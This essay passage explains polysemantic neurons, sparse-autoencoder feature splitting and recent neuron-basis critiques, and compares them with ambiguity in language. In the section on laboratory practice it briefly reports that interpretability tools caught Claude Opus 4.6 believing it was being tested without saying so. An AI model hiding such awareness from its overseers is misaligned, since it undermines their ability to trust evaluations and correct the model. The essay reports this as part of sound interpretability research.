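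Splitting also explains some features that had looked like mistakes. Small dictionaries contain features that respond to a single token wherever it appears, such as a "P" at the start of a word. These seemed odd because a network can predict what usually follows a token without using its neurons. In larger dictionaries, the "P" feature splits into many, each for "P" in a different context and with different effects on the next token. Similarly, a feature for "the" in mathematical writing makes words like "denominator" more likely to come next, while a larger dictionary has a feature for "the" in writing about machine learning that makes "dataset" and "classifier" more likely. One of the larger dictionaries has more than a hundred features that respond mainly to "the".

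Bricken and colleagues chose the number of features in each autoencoder, so one with 131,072 features does not show that 512 neurons represent 131,072 things. They conjecture that there is an ideal set of features, many of them in tight clusters, and that a small dictionary returns something like one feature per cluster. If so, the choice of size would matter less, and a small dictionary would be a useful summary of a large one. But their comparison shows that features can merge as well as split when the dictionary grows, so a large dictionary is not just a small one with its features subdivided.

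### Whether the features are the right ones

If features belong to the network or its data rather than to one run of the autoencoder, different dictionaries should contain similar ones. Bricken and colleagues trained a second transformer on the same data from a different random starting point, trained a new autoencoder on its activations, and found the closest match to each original feature. The Arabic feature had a counterpart with a correlation of 0.91, and the median correlation across all features was 0.72. The median for neurons in the two transformers was 0.46. This comparison slightly favours features, because each one had thousands of possible matches and each neuron had only 512. The two transformers also had the same design and data, which makes this the easiest version of the test. Even with a median of 0.72, many features had no close counterpart, perhaps because the two dictionaries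 split them differently.

Even perfect agreement between dictionaries would not prove that the features are correct, because every dictionary could make the same kind of mistake. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) assumed a known set of features, arranged in the ways the toy networks had produced, and worked out mathematically what an ideally trained autoencoder would recover. They left out the biases and the activity penalty to simplify the problem.

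In one of their examples, three features have the values 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. The first has a dimension to itself, and the other two share a dimension in opposite directions, so the network stores only the two numbers 0.5 and 0.2. The autoencoder then recovers 0.5, 0.2 and 0. The most active feature now seems weaker than the least active one, and the third has disappeared, yet the reconstruction error is zero because these values reproduce the stored numbers exactly. An autoencoder can only learn to reproduce the stored numbers, so a low reconstruction error does not guarantee that it has found the original feature values.

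Cui and colleagues prove that the problem disappears as features become extremely rare, because two or more are then almost never active at once. Otherwise, autoencoders generally do not recover all the true features. Cui and colleagues propose giving more polysemantic neurons less weight in the reconstruction error, and report that this made the learned features more monosemantic. Nobody knows how rare the features of a large language model are, so researchers cannot use the theorem to judge how far to trust a particular dictionary.

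### The return to single neurons

In autumn 2026, several researchers questioned whether neurons needed splitting at all. In the October essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata rejects *Zoom In*'s evidence from InceptionV1. Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped find the circuit in which a car detector seemed to spread into dog neurons, but now thinks this was a misreading because no later neuron uses that combination. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret. When Cammarata trained a network of the same size on the same data with newer architectural improvements, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were. If a shortage of neurons had caused the mixing, this change should not have removed it.

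Cammarata's working hypothesis is that most apparent polysemanticity arises because neurons grow offshoots during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think its triggers were unrelated. In preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, a language model with 32 billion parameters, about 90% of neurons had one main job and roughly another 7% had two related jobs. The count treats a neuron's positive and negative activations separately.

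This is very different from the median score of 0 that Bricken and colleagues reported. Their network had only 512 neurons for everything it had to do, so both results may be right. The methods also differ, since Cammarata's percentages depend on how many weak activations one counts and what one regards as a single job. In the toy networks, it was the weak activations that showed neurons to be polysemantic.

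In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) therefore tested whether weak activations matter. They used a version of Qwen that divides its neurons into groups, called experts, and uses only some of the groups for each token. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the activations in those experts to zero increased the model's loss by just 2.9%. The neurons' strong activations, which matter much more, mostly had one or a few causes. Written descriptions of neurons predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a given passage rather than in random text. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

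They measured this in only one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a pseudonymous reply by inneratom-ai (2026), applies the same 2.9% limit to 23 models. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that a model needs for each token falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but their number rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even if each neuron is easy to describe, that is a lot of neurons to follow for a single token.

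A neuron's effect on the output can also be simpler than the range of inputs that activate it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found a neuron that responds both to questions about a password-cracking program and to questions about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it makes the model more likely to write "John", since the program is called John the Ripper. Across the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less, so by this measure many neurons that look polysemantic from their inputs have a single effect on the output.

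Superposition may still occur elsewhere in these models. A transformer passes information between layers in a vector called the residual stream, to which each layer adds its output. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream because the need for compression is greater there, but not in the neurons because interference would cause too much noise. If that is right, dictionary learning would still be useful, but for a different part of the network from the one Bricken and colleagues split.

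### What the laboratories use now

The large laboratories have also become less committed to splitting networks into features, mainly for practical reasons. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team now chooses problems that bear directly on making advanced AI safe, and measures its progress on concrete tasks. It had already published negative results for sparse autoencoders on practical tasks.

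Researchers at Anthropic still use and develop the method. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) call sparse autoencoders "a valuable tool" and introduce a new variant. In May, Anthropic's Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) presented an alternative that needs no dictionary. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, they trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation vector in words and another to rebuild the vector from the description. They used this method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so.

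Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team has since changed its priorities too. The team used to aim mainly to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components. Over the past year it has turned to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as detecting reasoning that a model doesn't put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour.

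## How far the comparison with words holds

The comparison between neurons and words is weakest on how the senses are related, which is what defines polysemy. *Zoom In* used "polysemantic" only for neurons that respond to unrelated inputs, so the neuron for cats and cars is more like "bat", whose senses are unrelated, than "chicken", which can mean the bird or its meat. The term recalls polysemy, the common kind of ambiguity in English, although these neurons are closer to homonymy, which is rare.

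Someone still has to decide which inputs count as unrelated. In *polysemanticity is a misnomer*, a post on the forum LessWrong online by April 2026, the user Shiva's Right Foot gives the example of "gate". Speakers of a language with separate words for pedestrian gates and vehicle gates might think the English word was ambiguous, though English speakers see a single idea. Among real languages, Russian has one word for the hand and the arm, while Spanish has two. Linguists call such cases colexification, a neutral term that Alexandre François introduced in 2008. It means only that a language expresses two meanings with the same word, whether that word is vague, polysemous or homonymous. The definition of "polysemantic", by contrast, includes the judgement that the inputs are unrelated.

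Linguists can also check such judgements against other languages. Many languages use one word for blue and green, which suggests that the two meanings have something in common. Comparing separately trained networks is a less useful check for neurons, because the networks may combine the same unrelated features.

### Neurons with one broad idea

Shiva's Right Foot doubts that most neurons in language models are polysemantic in this sense. In OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 XL, the user found neurons for the closing remarks of sales emails, for groups of performers, and for modern fears such as 5G conspiracies. Each neuron responds to many different texts that share one recognisable idea. On this view, neurons represent basic ideas, which the network combines to represent something more specific. It could represent the Golden Gate Bridge, for example, by combining the ideas of a suspension bridge,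 San Francisco, the colour orange and steel. The most mixed neuron in the post responds to both cooking instructions and erotic stories, but the user saw a shared theme of pleasure and noticed that both kinds of passage used the word "cream".

This evidence is informal. *Shiva's Right Foot's Shortform* describes browsing a single layer in an online viewer, and the user doesn't say how many neurons fit the pattern. The viewer lists the strongest activations first. For the cooking neuron these were mostly recipes, and the erotic passages appeared only after clicking "show more", so someone who stopped at the first screen would have thought the neuron was about food. It is also easy to find a shared theme afterwards, as cats and cars can be linked as things one sees in the street.

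Olah and colleagues tested the cat-and-car neuron more thoroughly and found no shared shape. One well-examined neuron can show that such neurons exist, but not how common they are. The post's claim is about what is typical, so both could be right.

Shiva's Right Foot browsed layer 24 of 48, and this choice of layer also favours the post. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) found that many neurons in the early layers of language models respond to large collections of unrelated word sequences. Neurons that seem to track one thing, such as whether a text is Python code, were mostly in the middle layers.

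A survey of the whole model was much less encouraging. According to figures quoted in *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*, short written explanations captured more than half of the variation in activation for only 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons, or 1.7%. But a low score can also mean that the explanation was bad. A comment published with that article points out that a network's concepts need not be ones people already know. A researcher who had never studied thermodynamics might see only a jumble in a direction that tracks entropy. Cammarata's preliminary checks of a newer and much larger model are closer to what the post describes.

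### How context settles a meaning

Context resolves ambiguity for both words and neurons. Words like "loan" or "river" usually show which "bank" a writer means, and the other neurons in a layer similarly show which feature a neuron is responding to. Suppose a layer has five neurons and ten features, and each feature activates a different pair of neurons equally, much as in one of the toy networks. If neuron 1 fires, any of four features could be responsible, but if neuron 2 is the only other neuron firing, it must be the feature that activates those two.

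This stops working when several features are active at the same time. If neurons 1 to 4 all fire equally, the active features could be 1–2 and 3–4, or 1–3 and 2–4, or 1–4 and 2–3. Words rarely have this problem, because a speaker normally means one sense at a time, except in a pun.

Unlike surrounding words, the other neurons are also part of the feature itself. The Arabic feature that Bricken and colleagues found was spread over many neurons. But "bank" expresses its financial sense by itself, and a nearby word like "loan" only helps the reader choose that sense.

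Speech sounds may therefore be a better comparison, according to the blog post *Distinctive features in phonology and "polysemanticity" in neural networks* (2023). It endorses a remark by the blogger Scott Alexander that ambiguity in words and ambiguity in neurons are "two totally different concepts/ideas". English has between 38 and 49 phonemes, the sounds that distinguish words, depending on the variety. The linguists Roman Jakobson and Morris Halle described them with only 14 properties, such as whether the vocal cords vibrate. Each phoneme has its own pattern of properties, and each property belongs to many phonemes. A network's features are likewise patterns over neurons, and each neuron can belong to many features. This comparison is imperfect too, because each of the 14 properties has a clear meaning, which a polysemantic neuron lacks. Phonemes also come one after another, so nobody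 has to separate several patterns that have been added together.

Word vectors are a closer match than words, since the vector for "tie" is also a sum of directions spread over many numbers. It corresponds to the whole vector of a layer's activations in a network, not to one neuron. But the vector for "tie" combines senses that occur in different texts, while a layer's activations combine features that are all present in the same input.

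### What reuse saves

In *The communicative function of ambiguity in language*, Piantadosi, Tily and Gibson (2011) argue that ambiguity makes language better suited to communication, though some linguists have taken it as a sign of bad design. Part of their reasoning is very close to the theory of superposition.

They begin with a listener's uncertainty about which meaning $m$ a speaker intends, which they measure by its entropy:

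$$H[M] = -\sum_m P(m)\log_2 P(m)$$

If "bank" has two equally likely meanings, the uncertainty is 1 bit. If the conversation has made one of them 90% likely, about 0.47 bits remain. A word that supplied the full bit would partly repeat what the listener already knew. An efficient language leaves out what the context provides, so its words look ambiguous out of context.

Their other argument is that giving a word two meanings can save effort. Short, common and easily pronounced words are easier to use, but a language has only so many of them. If two meanings seldom occur in the same contexts, speakers can use the easier word for both. The first meaning then takes no more effort to express than before, and the second takes less, provided that listeners can easily work out which one is meant. Superposition similarly depends on features seldom occurring together.

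Piantadosi and colleagues tested the prediction that easier words have more meanings, using about 65,000 English word forms and roughly 300,000 each in German and Dutch. Shorter and more frequent forms had more homophones in all three languages. Forms with more typical sound sequences also had more homophones in German and Dutch, but not in English. Among about 25,000 English nouns, verbs and adjectives, words that were shorter, more frequent or more typical in sound had more senses in WordNet.

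Trott and Bergen (2020) disputed the result for homophones, arguing that typical sound sequences would produce more homophones anyway because they are more probable. Trott and Bergen (2022) then compared real vocabularies with a neutral baseline and found that frequent forms had fewer homophones than their sounds predicted, which suggests that languages reduce the work listeners must do to tell meanings apart. *On Homophony and Rényi Entropy* reports a methodological problem in the 2020 experiments and, after correcting it, finds no clear pressure for or against homophony. These findings complicate the comparison, because homonyms are the words that polysemantic neurons most resemble.

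Features may also come to share a neuron by chance. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues, 2024) describes how a neuron can become polysemantic even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. The random starting weights may link two features to the same neuron, and training then strengthens both links. So a neuron's having several uses doesn't show that the network needed fewer neurons as a result.

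Where reuse does save something, it saves length or effort in a language and neurons in a network. Piantadosi and colleagues cite earlier work which concluded that human memory probably doesn't limit the size of a vocabulary. A language can always add a word, but the new word may be longer or harder to use. Pilots accept a longer word when they say "Bravo" instead of "B" to avoid being misheard. A network layer has a fixed number of neurons, and according to the theory of superposition, features share neurons because of that limit.

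### Testing autoencoders on ambiguous words

Neither words nor neurons have an agreed number of meanings, and in both cases a larger dictionary tends to contain finer distinctions. With a network, researchers can check a split against the model's behaviour, as Bricken and colleagues did for base64. This can show that the model uses a distinction, but not how many further distinctions to draw.

Any experiment with ambiguous words therefore has to take its correct answers from a list that someone has made. In *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) tested whether an autoencoder gives different senses of a word different features. They used "polysemous" for words and "polysemantic" for activations. From an existing collection of sentence pairs, they selected 1,112, half with the same sense in both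 sentences and half with different senses. For example, "space" in a sentence about astronauts and in "the space between his teeth" counts as two senses, while the gap between the teeth and an open space in a jungle count as the same sense.

Minegishi and colleagues trained autoencoders on the fourth layer of GPT-2 small, whose activation vectors have 768 numbers. For each sentence in a pair, they found the feature that responded most strongly to the target word. The two sentences should share this feature if the word has the same sense in both, and have different ones otherwise. Accuracy was about 60% with 8 times as many features as numbers in the vector, 67% with 64 times as many, and 66% with 128 times as many. Guessing would give 50%.

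Minegishi and colleagues also compared three rules for deciding which features are active. ReLU keeps every positive value, JumpReLU keeps only values above a threshold, and TopK keeps the $k$ largest. Researchers introduced JumpReLU and TopK to get better reconstructions from fewer active features. ReLU had the highest F1 score, followed by JumpReLU and then TopK. The F1 score combines precision (how often pairs with the same strongest feature have the same sense) with recall (how often same-sense pairs have the same strongest feature).

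The table gives the best F1 score for each rule in the fourth layer. The last column is calculated from the published scores, and the bottom row describes a hypothetical autoencoder whose strongest feature never changes.

| Autoencoder | F1 score | Same-sense pairs with the same strongest feature | Different-sense pairs with different strongest features |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.762 | 90% | about 53% |
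| JumpReLU | 0.667 | 99.5% | under 1% |
| TopK, $k=384$ | 0.655 | 62% | about 73% |
| Always the same feature | 0.667 | 100% | 0% |

JumpReLU came second, but an autoencoder that separated no senses at all would get the same score. TopK separated different senses most often but came last, because it also separated many same-sense pairs and F1 doesn't directly count correct separations. In the sixth layer, ReLU was again first, but one version of TopK scored higher than JumpReLU. So the ranking doesn't show that JumpReLU is better than TopK at separating senses.

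Some of the results counted as errors may reflect reasonable distinctions. For example, an autoencoder with one feature for clearings and another for narrow gaps would be marked wrong on the jungle and the teeth. Minegishi and colleagues also acknowledge that the strongest feature may have nothing to do with the word's meaning. The test ignores nearly all of the roughly 531 features active at once in the ReLU autoencoder.

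To see what the strongest features represented, they looked at which tokens each one made more likely. For "space", these included "flight" and "gravity" in the astronaut sentence, and "occupied" and "vacated" in the sentence about teeth. The results for "ball" were less convincing. In a sentence about a dance, the top token was "oons", which turns "ball" into "balloons". That feature seems to reflect the word's spelling more than its meaning.

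Published autoencoders did no better. One for GPT-2 small reached 66% accuracy, while those for Pythia 70M and Gemma 2 2B reached 51% and 52%, hardly better than guessing.

### Same word or same meaning

A neuron that fires for both senses of "bank" may seem to respond to two unrelated concepts when it only detects the word. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, tried to measure how often this happens. They took 407 words, each with two clearly different senses, from texts with human-labelled senses. They then compared neurons' activations at one word in each of two sentences. The two words could be the same or different, and so could their meanings.

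In all nine models they tested, from 110 million to 70 billion parameters, activations were more similar on average for the same word with different meanings than for different words with the same meaning. In LLaMA-2-70B, the average cosine similarities were 0.117 and 0.076. Ait Hou and Hwa divide this difference by the full range between pairs that share both word and meaning and pairs that share neither:

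$$R = \frac{S_{\text{same word, different meaning}} - S_{\text{different word, same meaning}}}{S_{\text{both same}} - S_{\text{both different}}}$$

For LLaMA-2-70B the difference is 0.041 and $R$ is 0.45, so the full range is about 0.09. If sharing a word adds $w$ to the similarity, sharing a meaning adds $s$, and the two effects add up, then $R = (w-s)/(w+s)$. Under this assumption, the word contributes about 0.066, which is nearly three-quarters of the range rather than 45%, and the meaning contributes about 0.025.

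Some of this overlap is built into the models. They start with the same vector for "bank" whatever the sense, and the ratio for these initial vectors is already 0.71 to 0.89. Ait Hou and Hwa argue that the network adds to the overlap, because the ratio is higher still for first-layer neurons in the models that read from left to right. In GPT-2, however, it rises only from 0.713 to 0.735 and then falls to 0.29 by the last layer, so most of the network reduces the effect of the shared word.

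A left-to-right model also processes the target word without the words after it. In "the bank was covered in reeds", nothing before "bank" shows which sense is meant, so the model's activations at that word can hardly differ from those for a financial bank. This can't be the whole explanation, because BERT and ELECTRA, which use the words on both sides, show the same pattern.

Ait Hou and Hwa found a similar overlap in sparse autoencoders. Between 18% and 36% of the features active for these words responded about equally to both senses, and a dictionary four times as large didn't reduce the overlap. They conclude that such features represent the form of a word. But a feature can respond to both senses for other reasons, such as "bank" being a noun in each. Their main example responds equally to both senses of 232 words, including "foot", "church" and "kick", but it is active on 47.5% of all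 inputs, so it can't identify any particular word.

The models do distinguish senses, but with few neurons. Less than 1% of GPT-2's neurons responded very differently to the two senses of a word. Ait Hou and Hwa fixed neurons selective for one of the senses at their average activation. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by 2.62 on sentences with that sense and by 0.10 on sentences with the other. Fixing an equal number of neurons that did not distinguish the senses changed perplexity by less than 0.2 on both sets of sentences.

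Neither experiment compares related senses with unrelated meanings. Two of the main examples, "ball" and "bank", are homonyms by the usual test, which is whether dictionaries give the meanings separate entries. So the results don't show whether networks handle related senses more easily than unrelated meanings, as people do.

Shared words also explain only a small part of the polysemanticity that researchers measure. When Ait Hou and Hwa corrected for shared words in GPT-2, they reclassified 6.5% of the neurons flagged as polysemantic in layer 6, and 10.4% on average across layers. They consider this a lower bound, because the correction covers only the 50 neurons that best detect each word. In their data, 57% of the input pairs that activated flagged neurons shared a word, but they built the data from ambiguous words, so the figure doesn't apply to ordinary text.

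A shared word cannot explain why some neurons respond to unrelated things. One neuron that Bricken and colleagues examined activates on both academic citations and Korean text, which no single word could link. InceptionV1 has a neuron that responds to both cats and cars, but the network's input consists only of pixels, not words.
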